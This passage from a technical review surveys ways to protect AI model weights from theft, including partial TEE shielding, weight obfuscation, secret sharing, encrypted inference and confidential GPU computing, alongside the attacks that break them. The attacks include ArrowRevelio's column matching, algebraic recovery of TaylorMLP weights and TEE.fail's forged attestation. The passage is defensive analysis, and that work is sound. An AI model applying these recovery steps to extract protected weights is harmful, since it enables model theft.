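TEESlice suits language models in one way, because many developers already fine-tune them with a similar method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a grid of weights and trains two thin grids beside it. The thin grids for a 768 × 768 grid might measure 768 × 4 and 4 × 768, together about 1% of the original size. Li, Zhang and colleagues used these adapters as the private slices and pruned the ones with the smallest weights. The remaining adapters needed less than 0.1% of the model's computation. The networks in this test were vision transformers, which classify images, although the researchers describe it as a test on large language models. Their only language experiment with a stealing attack used BART, an older and much smaller model, on three classification tasks. The attacker's copy averaged 55% against TEESlice, 56% against full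 shielding and 81% against no protection.

Masking is harder in a transformer. In the attention mechanism, the model multiplies two sets of activations, q and k, and both depend on the user's input. With a mask on each, the product is:

(q + r₁)(k + r₂) = qk + qr₂ + r₁k + r₁r₂

The TEE can calculate only the last term in advance. Removing the two middle terms takes as much work as multiplying q by k, so sending that multiplication to the GPU saves no work. Li, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing some attention modules with a linear version that masks can protect. The linear version performs worse, so they use training to select which modules to replace.

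Masks cause problems even in the linear layers. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that computing the effect of a fresh mask each time is too slow for large models, so designers build masks from a small stored set, and this reuse lets an attacker work out the secrets.

Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *SecureInfer*, put much more of the model in the TEE: the weight grids of the attention mechanism, the feed-forward blocks and the LoRA adapters. They measured its speed on a cut-down LLaMA-2 with only four layers:

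| Where the model runs | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| GPU only | 17.40 |
| SecureInfer | 8.44 |
| TEE only | 1.81 |

SecureInfer was about 2.1 times slower than the GPU alone and 4.7 times faster than the TEE alone. With four layers, it used 1.8 times as much energy per token as the GPU alone. These overheads are moderate, but the benefit is unclear. The protected components include most of a transformer's weights, so SecureInfer is closer to shielding the whole model than to shielding a few layers. The paper is also inconsistent about where the non-linear steps run, which is in the TEE according to the abstract but on the GPU according to a later table.

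In the security test, the attacker sent 1,000 queries and trained a smaller model on the answers, without using any exposed weights, so the test didn't examine the partition. With the defences on, the share of tokens on which the copy matched the original fell from 83% to 56%. SecureInfer also adds random changes to its outputs, and these must explain the fall, because where the layers run makes no difference to an attacker who sees only outputs. An attack that fills in the hidden weights from the public LLaMA-2 would be a much better test.

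*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to speed up the TEESlice approach. Putting every LoRA adapter in the TEE requires a lot of data to move between the TEE and the rest of the computer. AegisGuard adds noise to the adapters during training to find which would be most useful to a thief, then shields and compresses only those. Stolen copies of the model reached about 39% accuracy, the same as with full shielding. AegisGuard ran two to three times faster than earlier partial-shielding designs and used a quarter of the TEE memory.

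AegisGuard gains speed by leaving some adapters exposed, but those adapters were also trained on private data. TEESlice keeps private information off the GPU by design, whereas AegisGuard's security depends on correctly measuring which adapters a thief could use. Magnitude and DarkneTZ relied on similar measurements, and a better attack defeated both.

### What the slices protect

The part that TEESlice leaves exposed is a model anyone can download, so copying it doesn't help a thief at all. The ratio in the repair test is therefore one, the best possible result for a division.

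Even at a ratio of one, a competitor with similar data could make the repair for a modest sum by fine-tuning the same backbone, because the slices contain only what fine-tuning added. TEESlice therefore protects a hospital's specialised classifier only to the extent that others lack similar data. A thief can still copy the model by querying it, as with full shielding.

The protection doesn't extend to the backbone's own abilities. This hardly matters to a vendor who downloaded a public backbone, but a developer who spent hundreds of millions of dollars on pretraining would have to expose its own backbone to protect a much cheaper part of the model with TEESlice. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this kind of theft, in which the thief wants a capable language model as a base for other tasks. *Amulet* (2025) similarly points out that when only part of any model is shielded,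 the larger exposed part still contains some of what the original model learned.

The same limit applies to dangerous knowledge. Keeping the slices in secure hardware doesn't help if a public backbone can already explain how to culture a pathogen. If the knowledge came only from private fine-tuning, the slices would hold it, and leaking the rest of the model would add no danger. But language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, so a developer who wanted to contain dangerous knowledge this way would have to set the partition before pretraining began.

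## Disguising the exposed weights with secret transformations

TEESlice protects only what fine-tuning adds to a public model. To protect more, a developer could disguise the private weights and send them to the untrusted GPU too. The device's owner can then copy every weight, but the TEE holds a small secret that corrects the GPU's results. The secret is the held-back part, and the disguised weights are the remainder. An attacker repairs the model by undoing the disguise.

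The TEE has to be able to undo the disguise with little computation. Adding a random number to every weight would hide the weights well, but the TEE would then have to multiply each input by the whole grid of random numbers to correct the result. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that this takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE was meant to avoid. Most designers therefore choose secrets with a simple structure. They multiply each column of a weight grid by its own secret number, shuffle the columns, or do both. For a grid with 768 columns, as in the language model BERT-base, undoing this takes hundreds of times less work than the multiplication.

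### Why scaling and shuffling fail

A grid with two columns is enough to show the problem. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a public model, multiplies the private columns by 2 and 10, and swaps them:

| Weights | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Public base model | (3, 4) | (5, 1) |
| Private model | (3.1, 4) | (5, 0.9) |
| Disguised model | (50, 9) | (6.2, 8) |

For the input (1, 2), the private columns give 3.1 + 8 = 11.1 and 5 + 1.8 = 6.8. The GPU has only the disguised columns and returns 68 and 22.2. The TEE swaps these two results, divides by 2 and 10, and gets 11.1 and 6.8.

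Each disguised column still points in its original direction, although its numbers look nothing like the private ones. Dividing the second entry by the first gives 0.18 and 1.29 for the disguised columns, and 1.33 and 0.2 for the public ones. These ratios nearly match in reverse order, so an attacker can tell that the developer swapped the columns. The attacker then shrinks each disguised column to the length of its matching public column and gets (3.06, 3.95) and (5.02, 0.90), which are close to the private weights.

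Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, turned this idea into an attack called ArrowMatch. For each disguised column i, it picks the public column with the closest direction:

match(i) = the j that minimises the distance between disguised column i and public column j

The distance between two columns is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. On average, a fine-tuned column was 0.0006 away from its public original and 0.80 away from the next closest column, so the attacker was unlikely to match it to the wrong one. After matching the columns and estimating their lengths, the attacker fine-tunes the rebuilt model on less than 1% as much data as the victim used.

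Wang and colleagues tested five published disguises, including those of SOTER and ShadowNet, on BERT, GPT-2 and a vision transformer. In the three base-sized models, the ArrowMatch attack matched at least 99.98% of the columns correctly. The resulting copies were on average 1.64 to 1.68 times as accurate as copies made by an attacker who could only query the model, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection.

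Earlier designers often tested their disguises against an attacker who fine-tuned the disguised weights as they were. When Wang and colleagues repeated that test, the resulting copies were only 0.62 to 0.68 times as accurate as those of an attacker who could only query the model. The disguised weights seemed worse than useless only because the attacker had not tried to undo the disguise.

### ArrowCloak's shared mask

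A disguise that mixes columns together would hide their directions. One earlier design, GroupCover, does this, but the TEE then has to do heavy multiplications to undo it. Wang and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called ArrowCloak. It adds up the private columns w₁ to wₙ in secret proportions to make a single mask v, then adds a different amount of that mask to each column:

v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ

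disguised column i = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Finally, it shuffles the columns. For the whole grid W, this becomes

W_obf = (WD + vqᵀ)Π

where D holds the scales p₁ to pₙ, q is the list of mask amounts and Π is the shuffle. When the GPU returns XW_obf for an input X, the TEE recovers the correct result as follows:

XW = XW_obfΠ⁻¹D⁻¹ − (Xv)qᵀD⁻¹

The TEE has to multiply the input X by only one column, v, instead of hundreds. On GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, ArrowCloak took 6.4 seconds per input, compared with 23.3 seconds when the TEE ran the whole model.

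ArrowCloak worked well against ArrowMatch. The average accuracy of the copies fell to 1.10 times the query-only attacker's, and the angles between the disguised columns and their public originals were almost as large as they would be for random columns.

### The appeal to Learning with Errors

Wang and colleagues also argued that undoing ArrowCloak is as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies many modern encryption methods. Someone who knows the grids A and B has to find the secret grid S in

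B = AᵀS + E (mod u)

Here E contains small random errors, and "mod u" means that the numbers wrap around at a large prime u. Ordinary algebra would solve the problem without the errors, but cryptographers believe that no efficient method exists when they are present.

ArrowCloak's weights satisfy an equation that looks similar:

W_pre = W_obf H⁻¹ + (W_pre − W)

The public weights W_pre correspond to B, and the disguised weights correspond to Aᵀ. H combines all of ArrowCloak's secret steps, so its inverse corresponds to S. The changes from fine-tuning, W_pre − W, correspond to the errors.

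*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* shows that this resemblance proves nothing about security. A proof that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as Learning with Errors is to solve would have to show that any method of breaking ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Writing ArrowCloak as a Learning with Errors problem shows at most the reverse, that a method for solving Learning with Errors would break ArrowCloak. A special case of a hard problem can still be easy. For example, 10¹⁰⁰ is easy to factor, even though nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers in general.

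The arithmetic is also wrong. Learning with Errors uses whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues multiplied each grid by a large constant and rounded the results. The product of two such grids is therefore multiplied by the constant twice, while the other terms are multiplied by it only once, so the equation no longer holds. Similarly, 3 × 2 = 6, but if each number is multiplied by 10, 30 × 20 does not equal 60.

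The last gap is that A and the errors both depend on the private weights in ArrowCloak, whereas in standard Learning with Errors, A is uniformly random and the errors are independent of it. Wang and colleagues checked only whether the fine-tuning changes followed a bell curve and varied enough. In BERT, the changes passed both checks in all 73 protected layers, but the attack described next still matched every column.

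### ArrowRevelio

A scheme with a flawed proof may still be hard to break, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) also describes an attack on ArrowCloak. The attack, called ArrowRevelio, exploits the fact that every column in a grid receives some amount of the *same* mask.

Suppose each column in the earlier example had a third entry, and the mask changed only that entry. The attacker could ignore the third entry and match the columns by their first two. ArrowCloak's real mask changes all the entries, but always in the same direction, so the attacker can find that direction and ignore it:

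1. Find the direction in which the disguised columns vary most, using a singular value decomposition. The mask combines many columns and is much larger than any one of them, so this direction, û, is almost exactly the mask's.
2. Remove that direction from both the public and the disguised columns, by multiplying them by I − ûûᵀ.
3. Match what remains of the columns by direction, as in ArrowMatch, but require every column to have exactly one partner.
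4. For each pair, find the scale p and mask amount b that best fit the equation below, then solve it for the private column.

disguised column ≈ p × public column + b × û

private column ≈ (disguised column − b × û) ÷ p

The public column only helps to estimate p and b. The recovered weights come from the disguised column, so they keep the changes from fine-tuning.

ArrowRevelio needs no queries and no training data, and it took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base. Across six model-task combinations, it recovered 99.92 to 100% of the correspondences between public and disguised columns. The three copied classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. The two copied image generators were less exact. In six sample pictures, the copy of the emoji generator kept the main subject but changed details such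 as accessories and backgrounds.

The reused activation masks that Saini and colleagues studied have a similar weakness.

ArrowRevelio depends on having the right public model. When the attacker used a separately pretrained version of GPT-2 with the same architecture, the attack matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy got 51.83% right on a task with two possible answers. A developer who pretrained a model privately would therefore be safe from this attack, at least until a closely related model became public.

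### Adding more mask directions

ArrowCloak could use more than one mask direction. The number of directions is the mask's *rank*. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports results for higher ranks with BERT-base, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The last column compares the TEE's extra work with the work of running all the protected multiplications inside the TEE, counted in operations rather than measured time.

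| Mask rank | Columns matched | Copy agrees with original | TEE's extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

At rank 512, the copy agrees with the original about as often as a coin toss would. The attacker can still match nearly all the columns, but can't separate the private weights from the mask in the 512 of each column's 768 dimensions that the mask covers. But at this rank the disguise saves the TEE no arithmetic. At rank 256, the TEE still does half the arithmetic, and the copy is clearly better than guessing.

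Zhou and colleagues found that the problem extends well beyond ArrowCloak. They showed that the weight disguises in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

W_obf = (W + S + L)DΠ

S changes a few individual weights, L is a low-rank mask, D scales the columns, and Π shuffles them. None of these steps mixes the private columns together in a way that hides most of their directions.

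Many schemes change the secret every few rounds so that an attacker can't gather evidence about it. But each change gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights, and Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, can separate out the low-rank mask from four versions. The attacker then matches the columns to a public model and fine-tunes the result. Collapse produced accurate copies of models protected by ArrowCloak and by the low-rank masks that Xiong, Sun and colleagues proposed in *LoRO*.

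Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger disguise that mixes columns and alters rows. It reduced the copies' accuracy to the query-only level on average. But they tested it only against Collapse in its existing form, and they don't claim it would resist other attacks. ArrowCloak had done almost as well against ArrowMatch, the attack it was built to stop.

### Publishing a disguised model

A developer could also publish a disguised model that anyone can run without secure hardware. TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme, replaces the weights in a transformer's feed-forward blocks with other numbers that give nearly the same outputs but make the model up to eight times slower. Its designers hoped to keep the original weights secret and prevent fine-tuning. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) recovered the original weights with algebra.

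Part of a feed-forward block multiplies a weight w by A(z + b), where z is the input, b is another learned number and A is a fixed non-linear function. TaylorMLP hides w and b by publishing the terms of a Taylor series, which approximates a curve using its slope, the change in its slope and so on, all measured at one point:

Θₙ = w × A⁽ⁿ⁾(x) ÷ n!, where x = z₀ + b

A⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of A, and z₀ is a published reference point. Each Θₙ multiplies w by an unknown number, which seems to hide it. But the same w appears in every term, so dividing one term by another cancels it:

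Θ₁ ÷ (2 × Θ₂) = A′(x) ÷ A″(x)

The attacker knows the left side and the function A, so x is the only unknown. Suppose A(x) = x³, w = 5 and x = 2. The published terms are Θ₁ = 5 × 12 = 60 and Θ₂ = 5 × 12 ÷ 2 = 30. The left side is 60 ÷ 60 = 1, and the right side is 3x² ÷ 6x = x ÷ 2, so x must be 2. The attacker then divides 60 by 12 and gets w = 5.

Yang and colleagues attacked six models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights. They recovered 99.76 to 100% of the disguised weights to within 1% of their true values. Attacking the largest model took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer without a GPU and cost an estimated $0.22. The ratio in the repair test is therefore practically zero. Unlike ArrowRevelio, this attack doesn't need a public base model.

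They also proposed formal definitions so that designers could state exactly what a scheme should prevent:

- *Weight recovery:* an adversary who has the published weights should have almost no chance of recovering the originals.
- *Efficient inference:* an adversary should not be able to get the model's answers with less computation than the published version requires.
- *Indistinguishability:* an adversary who sees two possible sets of original weights should not be able to tell which one the developer published in disguise.

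Preventing weight recovery is the weakest of these goals, because a thief can often copy what a model does without finding its exact weights. A scheme that fails to prevent recovery also fails the other two goals, because someone who recovers the original weights can run them at full speed and compare them with the two candidates.

Even an unbreakable version of TaylorMLP would do little to contain dangerous knowledge. Anyone can run the published model, so if the original could explain how to make a toxin, the disguised version could too, only more slowly. It would fail the first test for a safe leak even if the thief repaired nothing. A disguise prevents this only if running the model also requires a secret that the thief doesn't have.

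### Changing the disguise over time

In the Unextractable Protocol Models that Long and colleagues designed, the missing ingredient is compatibility between the pieces. Many participants each hold one block of layers, and the blocks regularly change in ways that cancel out. If one block ends with a weight grid V and the next begins with a grid U, the first participant generates a random invertible grid T, and the two participants update their weights:

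V ← VT

U ← T⁻¹U

The product stays the same, because (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU. Both participants then discard T.

Suppose V and U are single numbers instead of grids, and V is 2 and U is 5, so their product is 10. If the first T is 4, V becomes 8 and U becomes 1.25. If the next T is 0.1, V becomes 0.8 and U becomes 12.5. The product is still 10 after each change. But a thief who copied V after the first change and U after the second has 8 and 12.5, whose product is 100.

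The thief in this example could divide by 10. In Llama 3.2 1B, each T is a grid of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers, and the thief would need the product of all the changes between the two thefts, a product Long and colleagues call the *bridge matrix*. Participants see the latest T when they hold a block, so they can connect two consecutive versions. To prevent this, newcomers must wait for two changes before they receive a block.

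These changes mix every column with every other, which would have added too much overhead in the schemes for TEEs. Here the overhead is low because the neighbouring block absorbs the inverse once, so the disguise doesn't have to be undone for each input. The model then runs normally until the next change. For Llama 3.2 1B with a change every 30 seconds, Long and colleagues estimated that answering queries would take about 3% more time, 0.1% more bandwidth and 10% more GPU memory. In training, the changes added 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to the memory.

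The researchers used Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B to test whether the model still worked after the changes. At 32-bit precision, perplexity rose by less than 0.01 after 10,000 changes. At lower precision, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable, unless the researchers kept a more precise copy on disk and applied the changes to that. The training tests used three sizes of GPT-2. All the tests ran on single machines that simulated a network, so the overheads could be quite different on real computers connected over the internet.

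### Repairing pieces from different moments

Long and colleagues measured their repair figure of at least 60% on models stitched together from Meta's Llama 3.2 1B weights and those of a version they trained themselves. The figure compares the tokens needed to lower a stitched model's perplexity from above 60,000 to 20 with the tokens needed to reach 20 from random weights.

This figure is high for a thief who has every layer, but it applies to a fixed and fairly modest target. The experiment doesn't show what share of Meta's much longer training a thief would need to match the original model. It also tested only ordinary fine-tuning, not methods designed to find the bridge matrix directly.

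An attacker who saw the same input pass through the model at both moments could find that matrix without training. If X(t) and X(t′) are the activations for that input at the boundary between two blocks, then

X(t′) = X(t)T̂

where T̂ is the bridge matrix. With enough varied activations, the attacker can solve this equation, and the cost of repair falls almost to zero. An attacker might try to arrange this by sending the same prompt twice as a customer. Long and colleagues consider attempts to force identical inputs impractical and easy to prevent, but the scheme's security depends on preventing them.

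A public base model might give an attacker another shortcut. If the stolen blocks came from a fine-tuned copy of Llama, the attacker could look for the rotation that best lines up each stolen grid with its public original, much as ArrowMatch does with shuffles. Long and colleagues mainly have in mind models that the participants train together from scratch, which would have no public original.

If a thief takes all the pieces at one moment, the transformations cancel and the model works immediately without repair, so Long and colleagues put the excludability ratio at zero. They assume that ordinary security measures prevent such a theft. Pieces from three consecutive versions are also enough, because the thief can convert the earliest and latest to match the middle one.

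The chance that a dishonest participant collects every block within three consecutive versions is roughly

(N − 2) × (3pR)^S

where N is the number of changes, p the share of computers the attacker controls, R the number of copies of each block and S the number of blocks. This assumes that the system assigns computers to blocks at random after every change. Take a system with ten blocks, three copies of each and a million changes, which is about a year at one every 30 seconds. An attacker with 0.1% of the computers would have less than one chance in 100 trillion. An attacker with 5% would almost certainly succeed. Long and colleagues therefore suggest leaving each computer with the same block for as long as possible.

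A developer who keeps every block in one data centre would gain much less, because a thief who broke in could copy all the blocks to a hidden file between two changes, then smuggle the file out over the following weeks.

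## Protecting the whole model instead of a part

A stolen layer helps a thief even if it is disguised, because disguising it only rearranges the real weights. A developer can avoid this by storing the model in pieces that each contain no information about it, instead of dividing it by layer or function.

### Secret sharing

Adi Shamir published a way to make such pieces in 1979. In secret sharing, the owner turns a secret into several shares and chooses a threshold, the number of shares that someone needs to recover it. Suppose the secret is a weight of 7, and the owner wants three shares, any two of which are enough. The arithmetic wraps around at 11, so every value lies between 0 and 10. The owner picks a random number, say 5, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at the secret:

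f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 11)

The three shares are f(1) = 1, f(2) = 6 and f(3) = 0. The first two holders can see that the line rises by 5 from one share to the next. To step back from f(1) to f(0), they subtract 5 and get 1 − 5 = −4, which wraps around to 7.

A single holder learns nothing about the weight from their share. A share of 1 fits a weight of 7 with a slope of 5, a weight of 3 with a slope of 9, or a weight of 0 with a slope of 1. For each of the 11 possible weights, exactly one slope produces this share. Because the owner chose the slope at random, all the weights remain equally likely, however much computing power the holder has.

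Protecting only a subset of layers is very different from protecting the whole model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* that even 25% of a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities, since many models consist of separate experts. If the owner had split every weight into shares, as above, a thief with one holder's shares would have to train the whole model from scratch, so the ratio in the repair test would be one.

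The owner can also make old shares useless by changing the slope. If the slope becomes 7, the shares become 3, 10 and 6, and the secret stays the same. If a thief copied the first share before the change and the second share after it, the two shares would be 1 and 10, which give the wrong weight, 3. The changing blocks that Long and colleagues designed work similarly, but a thief with mismatched blocks could still skip some of the training.

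### Storing weights and using them

Each share is as large as the secret, so three shares of a one-terabyte model take up three terabytes. Storing them costs little compared with training the model. Encrypting the weights and splitting only the key into shares costs even less, because the key is only a few hundred bits long. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every new copy of the full weights, and splitting the key among them could enforce that rule.

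Protecting the weights is harder while the model is running, because a GPU needs the actual weights and someone has to combine the shares or decrypt the file first. A model that serves customers around the clock needs its weights assembled the whole time, and anyone who fully controls an ordinary server can copy them. Secret sharing and encryption therefore protect backups and models in transit, but not the copy that answers queries. To protect that copy, the developer has to compute without assembling the weights or assemble them in hardware that nobody else can read.

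### Computing without assembling the weights

With secure multiparty computation, the holders calculate with their shares and combine only the result. Suppose two holders split each number into two parts that add up to it, so that a = a₁ + a₂ and b = b₁ + b₂. To add a and b, each holder just adds their own parts. Multiplication is harder:

ab = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

The first holder can calculate a₁b₁ and the second can calculate a₂b₂, but the middle terms, a₁b₂ and a₂b₁, require a number from each holder. The holders have to exchange disguised messages to calculate those terms, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

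Homomorphic encryption needs only one computer. In an insecure toy version, the owner encrypts numbers by multiplying them by a secret number, 7, so 3 and 5 become 21 and 35. The computer adds these to get 56, and the owner divides by 7 to get 8. Real schemes also add random noise to hide the numbers. The noise grows as the computer works, so the computer has to stop regularly to reduce it, in a slow step called bootstrapping.

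The 1,000-fold and 24-fold overheads that Martic and colleagues cited in 2018 covered only computation. Homomorphic encryption also took more than 1,000 times as much space, and multiparty computation required sending more than 16 bytes for each multiplication of two-byte numbers.

Language models can now run under both methods, but very slowly. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used homomorphic encryption to run Llama-3-8B on a 128-token prompt. Reading the prompt alone took 94.5 seconds on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and 25.3 seconds on eight. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds on a GPU to write each token with the same model. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take almost 14 hours.

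In both systems, the customer's computer has to take part each time the model writes a token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) removes that requirement, so the customer can send a prompt and go offline. With this method, GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, took 544 seconds per token. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier multiparty computation systems that took about five and eight minutes per token with LLaMA-7B.

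These times are falling quickly. An earlier system called THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on an A100 GPU, and You and colleagues cut this to 24.6 seconds. But their system and the one from Yu and colleagues protect the customer's prompt and leave the weights unencrypted on the server. To hide the weights from the server, the developer would have to encrypt them too. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one, so protecting the weights would probably be slower than these figures suggest.

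A system that protects prompts can expose the model's weights. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a test in which one encrypted example took 1.86 hours and the customer's computer did some of the work between segments of the model. A determined customer could recover each segment's weights by running ordinary regression on the data that passes through their computer.

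### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing puts the whole model in a TEE that includes the GPU, and assembles the weights there.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how confidential computing works on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The developer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts that machine's memory so the server's administrators can't read it. The GPU blocks outside access to a protected region of its own memory, and the two chips encrypt the data they send each other. Before relying on the GPU, the virtual machine checks a report on the GPU's firmware, signed with a key derived from a secret built into the chip. This check is called attestation. A developer can require similar proof for the whole server before releasing the key that decrypts the model's weights.

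The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU's memory because the GPU has to calculate with them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes this memory as encrypted. But *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) agrees with Gu and colleagues that access controls protect it, and argues that this is why calculations inside the GPU lose almost no speed.

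The delays come from traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. A simulated step with 181 instructions took 2.4 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when they bundled the instructions. In tests with real models on B200 GPUs, well-configured software lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, and standard software lost 30 to 40%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%.

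Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 27% on the newer B300, and in one test they recovered 57% of the loss by switching off one scheduling option. They also found that the loss grows as GPUs get faster. The same software lost about 10% on a slower GPU and 26% on the B300, because a faster GPU speeds up the calculations but not the encrypted traffic. Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

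Even a 40% loss is small compared with waiting 14 hours for an answer. It is also similar to the smallest slowdown measured for TEESlice, which protects only part of a model. A developer with recent data-centre GPUs therefore has little reason to work out which layers to shield.

Confidential computing might also let a developer lease a model to someone it doesn't trust. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a prototype, built with the startup Mithril Security, for running a whole model on the borrower's servers. The hardware is meant to hide the weights from the borrower, and the developer can measure how much the borrower uses the model and switch the model off. The prototype was slow because it ran on Intel CPUs, and it still needed defenses against some hardware attacks.

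### Attacks on the hardware

A borrower who keeps the server in their own building can attack it physically. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device that sits between a server and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. They used second-hand parts and spent less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

The attack works because these servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. Chuang and colleagues watched for repeated values while an Intel server signed an attestation report, and used them to work out the secret signing key. Anyone with that key can sign a false report that a server is protected. The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation by using a report from a GPU in another computer while their own programs ran without protection. A developer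 who relied on these checks could send the key for its weights to an attacker.

Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their TEEs, and Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the encryption in its current CPUs. The Hacker News (2025) reported the attack in October, weeks after the release of two others. Some operators have responded by checking that a server is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only specific CPUs known to be in one. That makes sense for a developer's own servers but rules out leasing a model to an untrusted borrower.

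Remote attackers have less to exploit. Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data travels between the CPU and GPU. On some of them, an attacker who controls the server could see unencrypted information about the commands, or estimate the size of a transfer from its timing. None of this reveals the weights. However, the weights travel by a route that uses NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, and Gu and colleagues couldn't establish how well that route is protected. Yin and Wang add that on servers with several linked GPUs, a customer still can't verify the software that controls the links.

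### RAND's recommendations

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and set out five levels of security for model weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Level 4, which is designed with state attackers in mind, calls for it once it is available, on these conditions:

- The TEE resists physical attacks.
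- The TEE generates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key never leaves it.
- Only audited and signed code can run there.
- The code outputs only the model's responses.

RAND noted in 2024 that GPU versions did not meet the first condition, and *TEE.fail* shows that the CPUs they depend on don't meet it either.

RAND also recommends limiting how much data can leave the location where the weights are stored. At level 4, physical limits such as low-bandwidth cables would keep the data leaving each year below a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need 20 years to take everything. But if the thief stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and took only a quarter of the weights, the file would be 62.5 gigabytes and could be stolen in 15 months. RAND therefore advises developers to assume the weights are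 effectively at least ten times smaller than they appear.

Level 5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Weights that aren't in production would stay on a network with no outside connection. For weights in production, RAND proposes a new device based on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that protect especially valuable encryption keys. The weights would stay inside the device, which would permit only normal use and restricted fine-tuning. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn level 5 into requirements for data centres.

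Protecting the weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it. Such a leak makes it cheaper to train a rival model from scratch.

### What each guarantee depends on

| Method | Why a thief can't use what they have | What breaks it | Cost of running the model |
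|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | Too few shares contain no information | Enough holders collude | Someone must assemble the weights first |
| Multiparty computation | Each holder sees only shares | The holders collude | Minutes per token |
| Homomorphic encryption | Breaking the encryption means solving a hard mathematical problem | Someone steals the key or solves the problem | More than a minute per token |
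| Confidential computing | The hardware blocks access | A hardware flaw or a physical attack | About 1 to 40% of throughput |
| Splitting by layers | Retraining the missing part is expensive | Someone finds a cheaper repair | Very little |

Splitting by layers has the weakest guarantee, because a better retraining method or a newly released public model can undermine it long after the leak. With secret sharing, a thief who has too few shares will never get anything from them. Homomorphic encryption could fail if someone found a way to solve the mathematical problem it relies on. But cryptographers have studied such problems for decades, while researchers have tried only a handful of attacks on most layer splits.

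None of these methods prevents distillation. If a thief gets enough shares, steals the key or gets past the hardware, they have a working model that includes all its dangerous knowledge and needs no repair.

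## Confining dangerous knowledge to removable modules

A developer could limit what a thief gains by stealing a model if the dangerous knowledge were concentrated in a few known weights and those weights were stored separately. The developer has to choose the weights before pretraining and then steer the knowledge into them. A vendor using TEESlice similarly chooses weights before fine-tuning.

### Gradient routing

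In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which weights each text can change. For every weight, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies it by a number called a mask, which depends on the text:

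change in a weight = −(learning rate) × (mask for this weight and text) × (gradient)

Suppose a general weight and a virology weight are both 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and a virology text gives both a gradient of 2. Ordinary training lowers both weights to 0.8. If the mask is 0 for the general weight and 1 for the virology weight, the general weight stays at 1 and the virology weight falls to 0.8. Both weights still help to predict the text, because the mask affects only the weight updates.

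To remove a topic, Cloud and colleagues add new neurons to some layers, route the topic's data to those neurons during training, and delete them afterwards. A short round of training on other data then repairs some of the damage. They tested this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, and tried to remove stories containing words such as "forest" or "tree". When some of these stories had no label, routing removed the topic better than data filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of the training data. Filtering held up best against retraining on 64 of the removed stories when all of them had been labelled. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

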